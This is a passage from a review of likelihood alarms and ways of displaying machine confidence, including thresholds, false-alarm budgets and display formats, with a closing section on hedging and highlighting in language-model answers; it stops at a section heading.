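The conservative two-state alarm gave significantly fewer misses and significantly higher joint sensitivity than any of the other systems. This is surprising, because its detector left the most faulty containers unannounced. The four-level system gave significantly better joint sensitivity than the low-threshold two-state alarm, but the three-level system did not. The two likelihood alarms did not differ significantly from each other. None of the systems made a measurable difference to the arithmetic.

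The users of the conservative alarm performed best because they were consistent. They all made the same number of misses and the same number of false alarms, because they acted whenever the alarm sounded and let the container pass whenever it didn't. Most users of the low-threshold alarm answered some alerts and ignored others, in a pattern close to probability matching. With the four-level system, 10 of the 14 users ignored nearly all of the lowest warnings and seven answered nearly all of the higher ones, so many were in effect using the four levels as two.

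*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014), an earlier article on three of the same systems, shows the effect of inconsistency. It reports how often 44 students answered each kind of alert. The students could not tell true alerts from false ones at the same level, so their average response rates imply roughly the errors below. The last row shows the errors someone would make by answering every alert above the middle threshold.

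| System | Alerts answered, per 100 containers | Misses | False alarms | Joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state, low threshold | 38 of 68 | 14 | 22 | 0.6 |
| Three levels | 16 of 16 alarms, 12 of 52 warnings | 13 | 11 | 1.2 |
| Four levels | 16 of 16 alarms, 12 of 18 higher and 1 of 34 lower warnings | 10 | 9 | 1.6 |
| Everything above the middle threshold | 34 of 34 | 7 | 11 | 1.7 |

Someone who answered all 68 alerts from the low-threshold alarm would also have a joint d′ of about 1.7, with one miss and 39 false alarms. Choosing alerts at random adds noise to the detector's output and removes nearly two thirds of its sensitivity. With the likelihood alarms, people chose at random only among the warnings, so the loss was smaller.

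The two articles are probably not independent evidence. The 2014 article's 44 students, in three groups, are consistent with three of the four groups in the 2019 article, and both articles report the same detectors, predictive values and average age (26.3 years). But their analyses gave different results. In 2014, Wiczorek and colleagues found significantly fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer again with four. They attributed the improvement to fewer false alarms and found no significant difference in misses. The 2019 analysis measured joint sensitivity and used a more cautious test because the variance differed between groups. In that analysis, the advantages of three levels over two and of four over three were not significant. Other data are therefore needed to support using four levels rather than three.

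### How far the Berlin result carries

The students lost two points for a miss and two for a needless repair, so C was 1 and the cut-off was 50%. They would therefore have done best to ignore the low-threshold alarm completely, making 30 errors per 100 containers rather than the 40 they would make by answering every alarm. With each of the other three systems, the minimum was about 18 errors. A student with the three-level system could reach it by answering only the alarms, which meant two false alarms and 16 misses. For this payoff, the extra levels provided no useful information beyond what the conservative threshold provided.

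Whether users of the four-level system answered the higher warnings also made no difference to their score, because half of the 18 were true. Answering them all would prevent nine misses and cause nine false alarms. Much of the conservative alarm's advantage in misses came from containers like these, which its users always repaired and users of the four-level system repaired about two thirds of the time. An employer who cares more about misses than false alarms would value that advantage, but it earned the students no extra points.

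Suppose instead that a miss were 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A student who followed the conservative alarm perfectly would have 11 false alarms and seven misses, for a total penalty of 151. Answering every alert from the low-threshold alarm would bring a penalty of only 59. The experiment can't show whether people would actually do that, since heavier penalties for misses would probably have changed how the students behaved. It does show that a low threshold has no safety benefit if operators ignore half of the alerts.

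Zirk and colleagues acknowledge that few designers could adopt the system that performed best. Its conservative threshold makes it miss some events by design, which conflicts with fail-safe engineering, and a manufacturer may be liable for an event its alarm missed. They see medicine as an exception because a patient's condition often worsens gradually, so a higher threshold may delay an alert without preventing it. In other fields they recommend a four-level system as a compromise, because it still signals nearly every event and users respond to it much as they would to a conservative alarm.

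The compromise does more to protect the designer from blame than to make the plant safer. The lowest warnings covered about six of the 30 faulty containers, and most users ignored them. Those faults then went unrepaired, as they would have with a conservative alarm, but the operator was now responsible. The lowest level improves safety only if someone has a reason to use it, such as a second instrument to check, a free colleague, or higher stakes than usual.

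### Four, five, six and eight levels

People can use more than three levels when they have evidence of their own, though they take somewhat longer. Shurtleff (1991) asked participants to classify shapes as friend or foe with an aid that gave the probability of a foe in two, four, six or eight categories. He expected performance to peak in the middle, because too few categories would discard information and too many would be hard to use. In the easier of two experiments, neither the two-category nor the eight-category group differed significantly in sensitivity from the other aided groups. In the harder one, the two-category group did worse, but the eight-category group did not.

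That fits the contingent criterion model, in which likelihood information helps most when the operator's own view is poor. Participants with eight categories were also more confident in the easier task. But response times followed Hick's law, according to which the time T to choose among n alternatives grows with the logarithm of n:

$$T = a + b\log_2 n$$

Going from four categories to eight therefore adds a fixed delay of b. Shurtleff found this pattern both in correct responses and in responses people were unsure of. He also found that people called "foe" too readily when the aid put the probability at about 20%. The Berlin students, who had no other information, ignored warnings that were true about 20% of the time. Shurtleff's participants could also see the shape, however, and a suspicious outline may have persuaded them.

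St. John and Manes (2002) tested six levels in a visual search task. Each level showed how likely the target was to be at a given location, and people could hold the mouse over a location for a second to see it more clearly. They performed better than with a two-state aid. Six levels make sense here because people could inspect the most likely locations first and work down, so every level affected the search order. According to Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, the graded aid helped only when it was reliable, and it made people's search paths more complicated. Wickens and Colcombe point out that the participants had no second task, so a busy operator might not have had time for such an orderly search.

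Neither Shurtleff nor St. John and Manes included a three-level system, so their results can't show whether the benefit came from having many levels or just more than two. Another Berlin experiment, Balaud and Manzey's *The more the better?*, compared three, four and five levels in a multitask simulation. People made a higher percentage of correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, with no significant difference between four and five. Balaud and Manzey concluded that four is the best number, but the data support only the weaker claim that a fifth level brought no detectable benefit. The fourth level may have helped mainly by adding a threshold in a better place, as in the calculation for the operator with weak evidence.

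Misplaced thresholds could also explain some of the failures of likelihood alarms. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit of three levels over two in their cockpit experiments. Their middle level covered aircraft predicted to pass at three or four miles, distances that fall on either side of the boundary between a conflict and a safe passage. The table shows how many of the aircraft at each level were actually on a conflicting course.

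| | Two-state: alert | Two-state: silence | Three-level: alarm | Three-level: warning | Three-level: silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (higher threshold) | 78% | 29% | 81% | 48% | 28% |
| Second experiment (lower threshold) | 72% | 18% | 71% | 50% | 14% |

The top level was hardly more reliable than the two-state alert, and slightly less reliable in the second experiment, so pilots had no more reason to act on it at once. About half of the warnings were true, so pilots could learn little from one except that they should look. The three-level detector in the first experiment was also slightly less sensitive than the two-state one, with a d′ of about 1.15 against 1.33. The 12 pilots in that experiment responded to conflicts faster with three levels than with the two-state alert when tracking was easy, but more slowly when it was difficult. Designers hope for the opposite,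 since likelihood information is supposed to help most under high workload.

Swanson tested the spacing of thresholds. In her experiment, 115 students looked for an abnormal cell in pictures of five irregular shapes. Each picture appeared for two seconds, and half of the pictures contained an abnormal cell. Before each picture, most students saw a message from an aid with a d′ of 2. A two-state aid always displayed "normal" or "abnormal" and was right 84% of the time. Three graded aids each had two thresholds, placed symmetrically around the midpoint between the curves, and did not classify the picture when the score fell between them.

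| Distance between thresholds (standard deviations) | Pictures with a verdict | Verdicts that were right | Accuracy from following verdicts and guessing the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (two-state aid) | 100% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.75 | 82% | 90% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 64% | 94% | 78% |
| 2.25 | 47% | 96% | 72% |

The last column, derived from the detector's curves, shows the risk of a wide middle level. As the level widens, the aid's verdicts become more trustworthy, but more of the work is left to the person. Students with any aid did significantly better than those without one, but performance did not differ significantly between graded and two-state aids or among the three spacings. If anything, the graded groups tended to do slightly better than the two-state groups, apparently because their own inspection of the cells made up for the missing verdicts.

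With 23 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of spacing. It also measured only how well people detected abnormal cells, not how much effort they needed. Swanson describes a baggage-screening study in which McCarley (2009) found people more willing to use a graded aid than a two-state one, especially if the graded aid gave verdicts often. A middle level that covers half of all cases may therefore make people less willing to use the aid, even if it does not reduce their accuracy. *Selective Access to Decision Support as a Function of Event Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that likelihood cues work best when people can take in the cue and the raw evidence together, and that two-state cues work better when they can't.

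### Setting a threshold from a false-alarm budget

The cost rule requires the base rate and the cost of a miss, and a designer may know neither. The designer can instead decide what false alarm rate people will tolerate and set the lowest threshold that stays within it, so that the alarm catches as many events as that limit allows. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. It requires only recordings in which nothing was wrong, which are usually plentiful.

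According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, recommends that process plants average no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and have fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Real plants can far exceed these limits. After one incident, investigators from the oil company Esso counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute.

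Suppose the 10,000 cases from the worked example arrive over 24 hours. An alert then comes about every 52 seconds with the threshold at 1, every five minutes at 2, and every 49 minutes at 3. A rate of one alert every ten minutes, or 144 a day, corresponds to a threshold of 2.3. At that setting the system catches only 38 of the 100 events. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless response, the errors are together as bad as about 1,342 needless responses, 12% more than at the best threshold.

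By the backward formula, a designer who accepts this budget treats a miss as only about seven times as bad as a needless response. If everyone agrees that a miss is worse than that, the designer needs a better detector or more staff, because no threshold can both stay within the budget and give misses enough weight. A likelihood alarm partly solves this problem, because the designer can apply the strict budget to alarms that interrupt people and allow more warnings that operators can check when they have time. Whether they check those warnings depends on their workload.

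Xu and Sankar set a false-alarm budget for their alarm, which detects hidden vehicles by sound. They permitted false detections in 1%, 2% or 5% of the short stretches of sound without a hazard. Even these small percentages allow many false detections, because the software makes about ten judgements a second, or 36,000 an hour, and 2% of those is 720. Neighbouring detections merge into a single alarm, so drivers would hear fewer, but still 58 an hour at the 1% setting, 107 at 2% and 262 at 5%.

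A designer should therefore convert a permitted false-alarm rate into alarms per hour before agreeing to it. Raising the permitted rate from 2% to 5% increased the share of hidden vehicles detected from 88% to 93% and the average warning time from 1.7 to 2.15 seconds, but it also produced about two and a half times as many false alarms. Even the strictest setting produced one false alarm a minute, nearly ten times the rate that EEMUA 191 allows in a control room.

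Checking that a system meets a strict limit on false alarms takes more data than the researchers had. They had just over six minutes of hazard-free recordings, so a single false alarm counts as about 9.7 an hour. The three rates come from six, 11 and 27 alarms. Even if the system had raised none, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 29 an hour, by the usual rule that zero events in T hours are compatible with a rate of up to about 3/T. By the same rule, showing that a system raises no more than six false alarms an hour takes at least half an hour of hazard-free recordings with no false alarms, and showing a rate of no more than one an hour takes at least three hours.

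Besides raising the threshold, developers can meet a limit on false alarms by requiring the evidence to persist before the alarm sounds. An earlier acoustic detector, which Xu and Sankar used for comparison, found every hidden vehicle an average of 2.29 seconds before it came into view, but raised 350 false alarms an hour. Requiring the detection to last reduced false alarms to 185 an hour, but also reduced detection to 88% and the warning time to 1.88 seconds. Waiting filters out brief noises but leaves the driver less time to brake. Developers can also improve the evidence, which can have smaller drawbacks. Adding a measure of how quickly the sound was growing louder raised detection at the 2% setting from 88.1% to 90.5%, while false alarms rose from 107 to 117 an hour.

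### Leaving the threshold to the operator

Zirk and colleagues suggest that operators might set their own thresholds, and they cite two studies in which people given the choice preferred conservative settings. Letting them do so would suit the all-or-nothing way many people respond, but it assumes that operators can find a good setting. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* argues that they often can't, because they react strongly to false alerts, which makes it hard for them to judge the correct setting, and because they have difficulty collecting the information they need.

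In the worked example, an operator would have to go through 10,000 cases to encounter 100 events, and even then the estimated miss rate could be off by ten percentage points in either direction. False alarms are frequent and obvious, while a miss may go undiscovered for weeks. Someone who adjusts the threshold from experience will therefore tend to keep raising it until a serious miss occurs.

Operators know things that the designer doesn't, such as how much harm a needless shutdown does on a busy day. The designer can ask them how many needless responses they would accept to prevent one miss, then calculate the threshold from their answer, the local base rate and the detector's measured sensitivity.

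## Choosing the form in which confidence is shown

After setting the thresholds, the designer must decide what the operator will see or hear at each level. The same probability can appear as a colour, a word, a number or a picture, and each requires different work from the operator. In several experiments the choice of form made little difference, often because the confidence information could hardly have changed the best decision.

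### What each form asks of the reader

Suppose a machine considers a pump 80% likely to be faulty.

| Form | Example | What the reader has to do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Amber light | Remember what amber stands for | Only a few levels |
| Speech | A voice announcing a "probable pump fault" | Listen to the end | Leaves nothing to look back at |
| Word | "Probably faulty" | Guess what probability the word stands for | Readers guess differently |
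| Percentage | 80% | Know what it is a percentage of | Can look more exact than it is |
| Frequency | "8 of 10 such alerts were true" | Accept that this case resembles those ten | Small counts are unreliable |
| Bar or pie | Bar four-fifths full | Judge a length or an area | Small probabilities almost vanish |
| Running trend | Line rising from 30% to 80% in an hour | Tell a real change from noise | A rising line can look like a worsening fault |
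| Plot of outcomes | 20 dots, each a possible time of failure | Count the dots before a deadline | Takes space and some practice |
| Set of answers | "Pump or valve" | Choose among the answers | Hides which one is likelier |

Speech leaves the eyes free, and people can notice a patch of colour without looking straight at it. Sorkin and his colleagues tried both speech and colour in the first likelihood alarms. About one man in 12 has trouble telling red from green, so each colour also needs its own shape, position or label.

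Bars work badly for rare events. On a bar 100 mm long, the airport aid's three levels (85%, 7% and 0.05%) would measure 85 mm, 7 mm and 0.05 mm. The bar for a warning would look much like the bar for silence, although a threat is more than 100 times as likely after a warning. The designer could write "seven times the usual chance" instead, but an officer who doesn't know how rare threats are might overestimate the danger.

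A single percentage cannot express every kind of uncertainty. Passive sonar, for example, does not give a submarine crew a unique course, speed and range for another vessel (Kirschenbaum et al., 2014). The crew needs to know where the vessel could be, and an area drawn on the chart shows that more directly than a number.

### Why "probably" means different things to different readers

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was responsible for the estimate, had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

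Words such as "likely" cover a range of probabilities, and people disagree about where that range begins and ends. Readers also adjust the meaning to fit what they already believe about the event. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) found that people gave the same phrase a higher number when it described something common, such as snow in December, than when it described something rare, such as snow in October. If an alarm's "likely" already accounts for the rarity of a fault, an operator who knows the fault is rare may still read the word as a lower probability than the machine calculated, and so count the base rate twice.

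The wording of a probability can also affect what people decide to do. Teigen and Brun (1999) asked people whether they would recommend a migraine treatment. About nine in ten recommended it when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third did when told its benefit was "quite uncertain", although readers took both phrases to mean a probability of roughly 30%. The first phrase directs attention to success and the second to failure. A designer who changes "possible fault" to "fault uncertain" may therefore change how operators respond, even though the probability is the same.

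Printing the number next to a likelihood term helps readers more than defining the term in a glossary. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. Budescu and colleagues (2014) surveyed readers in 24 countries and found that they interpreted the panel's terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were closer to the definitions when the sentence itself included the numerical range. An alarm display has room to do the same, for example with "probable fault (80%)".

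A display can also show uncertainty with a picture instead of a word. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* describes an experiment in which a semi-automated car signaled its uncertainty with a shrugging cartoon character. People responded faster with the character than without it, and their trust followed the car's performance more closely. The article attributes this to the information the shrug conveyed, not to its human look, but comparing a shrug with no character at all can't separate the two explanations.

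### Reliability stated in advance

The simplest way to disclose confidence is to tell operators before they start how reliable the system is. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tried this with a combat identification aid, which sends a signal to a soldier's transponder and waits for a reply. A reply identifies a friend, but no reply means only "unknown", because a friend's transponder may be broken. In a simulation, 24 participants decided whether to shoot, and the aid's reliability varied between blocks. The half who were told its reliability adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than the half who had to work it out.

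In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 people look for mines in sonar images. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It was right on 83% of the images throughout, but its false alarm rate was 12% in one block and 24% in another, where it missed fewer mines. Half of the participants were told which rate applied. They trusted the aid more than the uninformed participants did, and their tendency to report mines stayed steady between the blocks. The uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid alerted more often.

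Neither the aid nor knowing the rate helped people detect mines better. After some practice, people working alone were right on 84% of the images, compared with 81% with the aid at the low false alarm rate and 82% at the high one. Two sources this accurate could together reach about 90% if their errors were independent. The errors were probably somewhat correlated, since people and aid judged the same image, but a pair that does worse than the person alone gains nothing from the aid's information.

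The wording of the disclosure may not have helped. Participants heard that the aid would raise a false alarm on 24% of "the trials", but it did so on 24% of the images without a mine. These were half of the images, so the aid raised a false alarm on 12% of all trials. The experimenters could also have said that 79% of the aid's alerts were true, which makes the same aid sound much more useful.

### A bar for every case

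A statement made in advance doesn't show the operator which alerts to doubt. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 students a separate confidence figure for each radar image. Each image appeared for one second, followed by a colored bar marked with the aid's confidence that the image contained a target (red for 75%, orange for 50% and yellow for 25%). The figures were accurate, so 18 of the 24 images marked 75% contained a target. The table gives the averages for clear images.

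| Stated confidence | Images with a target | Times people reported a target | False alarm rate | Number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 of 24 | 18.4 | 63% | 3.8 |
| 50% | 12 of 24 | 12.5 | 40% | 4.8 |
| 25% | 6 of 24 | 8.2 | 26% | 4.7 |

People clearly used the display. Their false alarm rate rose with the aid's confidence, mainly because few of the images marked 75% lacked a target. The number of false alarms was lowest at that level. Spain and Bliss describe the rising rate as a drawback and compare it to automation bias, the habit of following a machine instead of looking, but a person who uses the base rate well should have a higher false alarm rate at 75%.

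The students arguably followed the bar too little. Their hits and false alarms imply about seven errors on the 24 images marked 75%, but reporting a target every time without looking would have led to only six. They also imply about seven errors at 25%, where never reporting a target would have led to six. The shares of images on which the students reported a target (77%, 52% and 34%) are close to the stated percentages, which looks like probability matching, although the students also had their own glimpse of each image.

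The same bar had a different effect depending on how advanced people thought the aid was. Half of the students read that it was highly advanced, and the other half read that it was obsolete. With blurred images and a confidence of 50%, the first group reported a target 15.7 times out of 24 and the second 12.8 times. The description made no significant difference with clear images. People seem to have used the source of the percentage to decide how far to trust it. That would be sensible if the designer had not already calibrated the percentage.

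Colour, length and number always changed together in this experiment, so we can't tell which of them people used. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) varied two features of a display independently, again for combat identification. They showed the aid's reliability as a pie chart or as a random mesh, which replaces the slices with scattered coloured points. Each was either integrated with the symbol for the target's identity or separate from it. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately with the integrated displays, and they told friend from enemy better with the mesh than with the pie. In a second experiment with still scenes, the mesh had an advantage only when the aid was less reliable.

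Integration helps because a soldier who has to look in one place for "unknown" and another for "67%" may skip the second look, especially under fire. With an integrated symbol, the soldier can't read the verdict without also seeing how doubtful it is. Placement may therefore matter more than the choice between a pie and a mesh, and it adds no work for the designer.

### Displays that made no difference

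Other forms of display have brought no improvement. When Fletcher and colleagues (2017) added rings showing likelihood to sonar returns, people did no better. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) is the most thorough comparison of formats. People decided whether blue or orange dots dominated a picture, alone or with an aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid named a colour and showed how strong its evidence was. Two experiments used a raw value, a likelihood ratio such as 39:1 or a confidence rating, and a third used a verbal expression, with or without a spatial display.

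These formats differ considerably in how much calculation they require. When the two colours are equally common, a likelihood ratio of 39:1 means a probability of 39/40, or 97.5%, which few people would work out during a quick task. A confidence rating requires no such calculation. Yet performance was similar with all the formats, and far below what an ideal user could have achieved. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, reports that performance was also similar when the aid named only a colour.

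Participants could have gained from knowing the strength of the aid's evidence. Suppose a person is right 84% of the time without the aid, makes errors independent of the aid's, and uses the aid perfectly. This person would make about 53 errors in 1,000 pictures if shown only the colour the aid chose, and 37 if shown the exact strength of its evidence. The participants seem to have had difficulty combining the aid's evidence with their own, and presenting that evidence differently did not make this easier.

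Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested confidence expressed in words. In their experiment, 131 students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. For about half of the students, it also showed whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students were told beforehand, accurately, that the program was right 90% of the time when "highly" confident and 60% when "somewhat" confident.

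Overall, sensitivity was 1.98 with the labels and 1.99 without, and the labels had no measurable effect on speed, workload or trust. But people did pay attention to them, accepting "highly confident" recommendations more often and more quickly. As a result, they accepted more of the correct ones but rejected fewer of the wrong ones.

Even perfect use of the labels would have helped only slightly. When the students practiced without the program, they chose correctly about 83% of the time. If their own evidence was independent of the program's, an ideal user would be right on 86.5% of missions without the labels and 88.1% with them. The next table compares this ideal user with the students who saw the labels.

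| Label | Recommendations that were right | Right ones accepted, ideal user | Right ones accepted, students | Wrong ones rejected, ideal user | Wrong ones rejected, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 60% | 88% | 87% | 77% | 74% |
| Highly confident | 90% | 98% | 91% | 42% | 64% |

The students were close to ideal when the program was somewhat confident, but they were too suspicious when it was highly confident. The figures imply that they chose correctly on about 88% of the high-confidence missions, and they would have reached 90% by accepting every recommendation unread.

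### What the successful displays had in common

The size of the possible gain partly explains why studies disagree. Tatasciore's program always recommended the vehicle it rated better, so its advice was more likely right than wrong at both levels of confidence. A user with no other evidence should accept a 60% recommendation as readily as a 90% one. The confidence matters only when the user has moderately strong evidence against the advice. The same applies to Bartlett and McCarley's aid, which also named the more likely colour.

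Dividing a low-threshold alarm into levels can change the best response to it. In the Berlin experiment, the three-level system separated the alarms, which were worth acting on, from the warnings, which were not. Tatasciore and colleagues similarly suggest that graded alarms produce better results because the levels improve people's estimates of how likely a critical event is. People's answers changed far more from level to level with Spain and Bliss's bar, which had levels on both sides of 50%, than in the vehicle experiment.

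Results also depend on what researchers compare the display with. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* lists several studies in which such indicators helped. In one, by Antifakos and colleagues, people did better at a memory task when their memory aid showed its uncertainty. Studies of this kind compare more information with less, whereas Bartlett and McCarley mostly compared different forms of the same information, which are likely to produce smaller differences.

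A designer can show how the system reached its advice instead of grading the advice. Every student in Tatasciore's study worked half of the missions with extra graphs that showed how the program had scored each vehicle, including any weather or terrain it had taken into account. Sensitivity was about 1.8 without the graphs and 2.1 to 2.2 with them. It improved because the students accepted more of the correct advice. They did not reject wrong advice more often, even though the graphs showed which factor the program had overlooked or miscalculated.

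Sometimes a single fact is enough to decide whether to believe the system. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* describes software that pointed people to a target and was wrong whenever its data were more than 24 hours old or came from only one sensor. It was right 70% of the time overall, but someone who knew this rule could tell exactly when to ignore the software. The paper describes two ways of showing this information about the data, a line of text and a cluster of circles that were darker for older data.

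### Confidence that changes over time

The best-known success comes from aviation. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who acts on a wrong diagnosis can make a stall more likely. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator with help from a neural network that detected icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continuously updated graph of its confidence.

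The pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also judged the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. This last result may explain much of the benefit. A pilot who has seen that the diagnosis is doubtful can try a response, watch how the aircraft behaves and then change the response, whereas Bartlett and McCarley's participants could answer only once per picture.

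The graph also led some pilots into a bad habit. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, many reported that they always went against the aid when its confidence was low. With two possible diagnoses, this helps only if low-confidence advice is wrong more than half the time. If the advice is still right 60% of the time, a pilot who always does the opposite will be wrong more often than one who always follows it. A label such as "low confidence, but still the likelier diagnosis" would show that the advice is still more likely to be right than wrong more clearly than a low line on the graph.

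Engineers at ABB, a maker of industrial control systems, applied the same idea to oil pipelines. They built a tool that detects slugging, in which liquid collects in a pipeline and arrives in surges that can damage equipment. *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (Patange, Chidambaran and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's "confidence trace", which plots the calculated probability of slugging over time next to pressures and other readings. A line that stays high indicates a stable slug that probably needs action, while one that keeps crossing the alert threshold indicates a borderline case that somebody should inspect.

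The trace could be particularly useful because the tool delays its alerts by design. It takes a reading every five minutes, and the suggested starting setting requires two to four positive readings in a row, so an alert comes five to 15 minutes after the first of them. An operator watching the trace can see the probability rise during that time. The trace also shows spikes too short to trigger an alert, which a two-state alarm would not show.

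A smooth trace can mislead, though. A steady line shows that the model keeps giving the same answer, but that answer may be wrong if conditions are unlike those in its training data. The line can also stay just above a low threshold, so that a persistent alert means only a 35% chance of slugging. Patange and colleagues write that the trace builds operators' trust, but they ran the tool on four months of simulated data and report no test with operators, so its value in a control room is unknown.

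A display of confidence can be intermittent. The review of reliability indicators describes work by Okamura and Yamada in which a system showed a cue only when a person's behaviour suggested that their trust no longer matched its performance. The results suggest that this may work better than a permanent display, perhaps because people stop noticing a constant cue.

### Plots of possible outcomes

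Many warnings concern a quantity, such as the time until a tank overflows, rather than whether an event is present. The operator then needs to see how likely different values are, which a single percentage does not show. Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) designed the quantile dotplot for such cases. It divides a probability distribution into equal portions and draws each one as a dot. With 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance.

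Suppose each dot is a possible time until the tank overflows, and closing the valve takes ten minutes. If three of the 20 dots lie before the ten-minute mark, waiting any longer carries a 15% chance of an overflow. By the earlier cost rule, the operator should close the valve now if an overflow is more than about six times as bad as a needless closure. A colleague whose valve takes 15 minutes to close can use the same plot and count the dots before the 15-minute mark.

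Kay and colleagues tested the dotplot as a way to show when a bus would come. People's estimates of probabilities varied less with dots than with a smooth curve. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) then had participants choose when to leave for a bus, with earnings that depended on the choice. Participants who saw 50-dot plots earned on average 97% of the best possible expected payoff, five percentage points more than those who saw only a single predicted time, and their choices were more consistent. Participants did nearly as well with a cumulative curve, which gives the probability that the bus has come by each minute. They did worse with sentences about the uncertainty, and the effect of these sentences depended on which probability they mentioned.

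Commuters can take their time studying a plot and lose little by missing a bus, so the result may not carry over to an operator who has only a few seconds to respond. The dots would also add little for a yes-or-no event, since 16 filled dots out of 20 mean the same as 80%.

Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) tested hypothetical outcome plots, animations that show one possible result after another, each drawn at random from the distribution. People who watched them judged how often one quantity would exceed another more accurately than people who saw error bars or violin plots, which draw the whole distribution as a shape. The animations had no such advantage for a single quantity. Kale and colleagues (2018) found that the animations also helped untrained people recognize a trend in noisy data.

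The viewer of an animation has to count outcomes over time, which takes attention and adds chance variation. At two and a half frames a second, an operator who watches for ten seconds sees 25 outcomes. An overflow with a 20% chance might appear in from one to nine of them, whereas a static plot of 20 dots would always show it in four dots.

### Hedges and highlights in AI answers

A language model's answer usually contains signals of confidence, even if no one designed them. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely several models' answers were to be correct. When people saw the models' usual explanations, they overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate.

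The researchers then rewrote the explanations so that phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure" matched the model's internal probability. People's confidence moved closer to the models' accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models have since been replaced, but the finding about length concerns how readers respond to text. A hedge added to a long, fluent answer has to counteract the impression made by the rest of the text.

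Small differences in wording can affect how people respond to a hedge. Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made people agree with the system less and answer more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People may take an impersonal hedge as a remark about the state of medical knowledge rather than a reason to doubt the particular answer.

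People may also prefer a degree of hedging regardless of accuracy. Xu, Song and Lee (2025) found that moderately uncertain wording led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than very confident or very uncertain wording. A company that chose its model's tone by user satisfaction could end up with the same mild hedge on every answer, and readers couldn't use that hedge to decide which answers to check.

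Highlighting shows which part of an answer is doubtful. Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare cars using a search tool based on a language model. When the model gave wrong figures, people often accepted them. Colouring the figures according to the model's confidence helped people notice far more of the errors and choose more accurately.

Highlighting fails if it marks the wrong kind of uncertainty. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2025) gave 30 programmers an AI code-completion tool. Marking the tokens the model had given the lowest probability was no better than marking nothing. A programmer can give a variable any of a dozen good names, so each has a low probability even though none is a mistake. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which tokens a programmer would change. Marking the tokens it predicted made the work faster and the edits better targeted,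 and the programmers preferred it.

### Choosing from a set of answers

Conformal prediction gives a list of answers that grows when the model is less sure. Cresswell and colleagues (2024) tested such lists in a randomized trial in which people labelled images, the emotions in short texts and the types of names in sentences. The comparison group got lists of a fixed length that contained the right answer equally often. People were more accurate with the lists of varying length, probably because those lists were short when the model was confident and so left fewer wrong options.

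Lists do not always work better than a single best guess. Zhang and colleagues (2024), also studying image labelling, compared conformal lists with a model's top answer and with its top few answers. On easy images, the conformal lists were no better than the other displays and sometimes worse. A second option on an easy image mainly gives people a chance to pick the wrong one. The conformal lists helped most with images unlike those in the model's training data, particularly when the list was short.

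People can also reject the whole list. In an experiment with 2,751 participants, people who had to choose from the list did better than those who could also answer outside it (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024). The second group apparently left the list too often when it contained the right answer. Forcing the choice would be hard to defend in a hospital or a control room, where the list is sometimes wrong and the operator may be the only person who knows it.

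In a later experiment, Cresswell and colleagues (2025) found that lists improved people's accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others. Adjusting the lists so that they contained the right answer equally often for every group widened the gap. That adjustment lengthens the lists for the groups on which the model performs worst, and a long list leaves most of the choice to the person. Making the lists equally long for every group produced a smaller gap.

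## Designing for operators who have other tasks and can check the alarm

Most operators have other work besides watching for alerts, and many can look at the underlying data before they respond. A likelihood alarm is meant to let them act at once on alarms, cross-check warnings and otherwise keep working. People in experiments do respond differently to the different levels. Whether this saves time or prevents mistakes depends on how long a check takes, how conclusive it is and how important the interrupted work is.

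### When a check is worth the interruption

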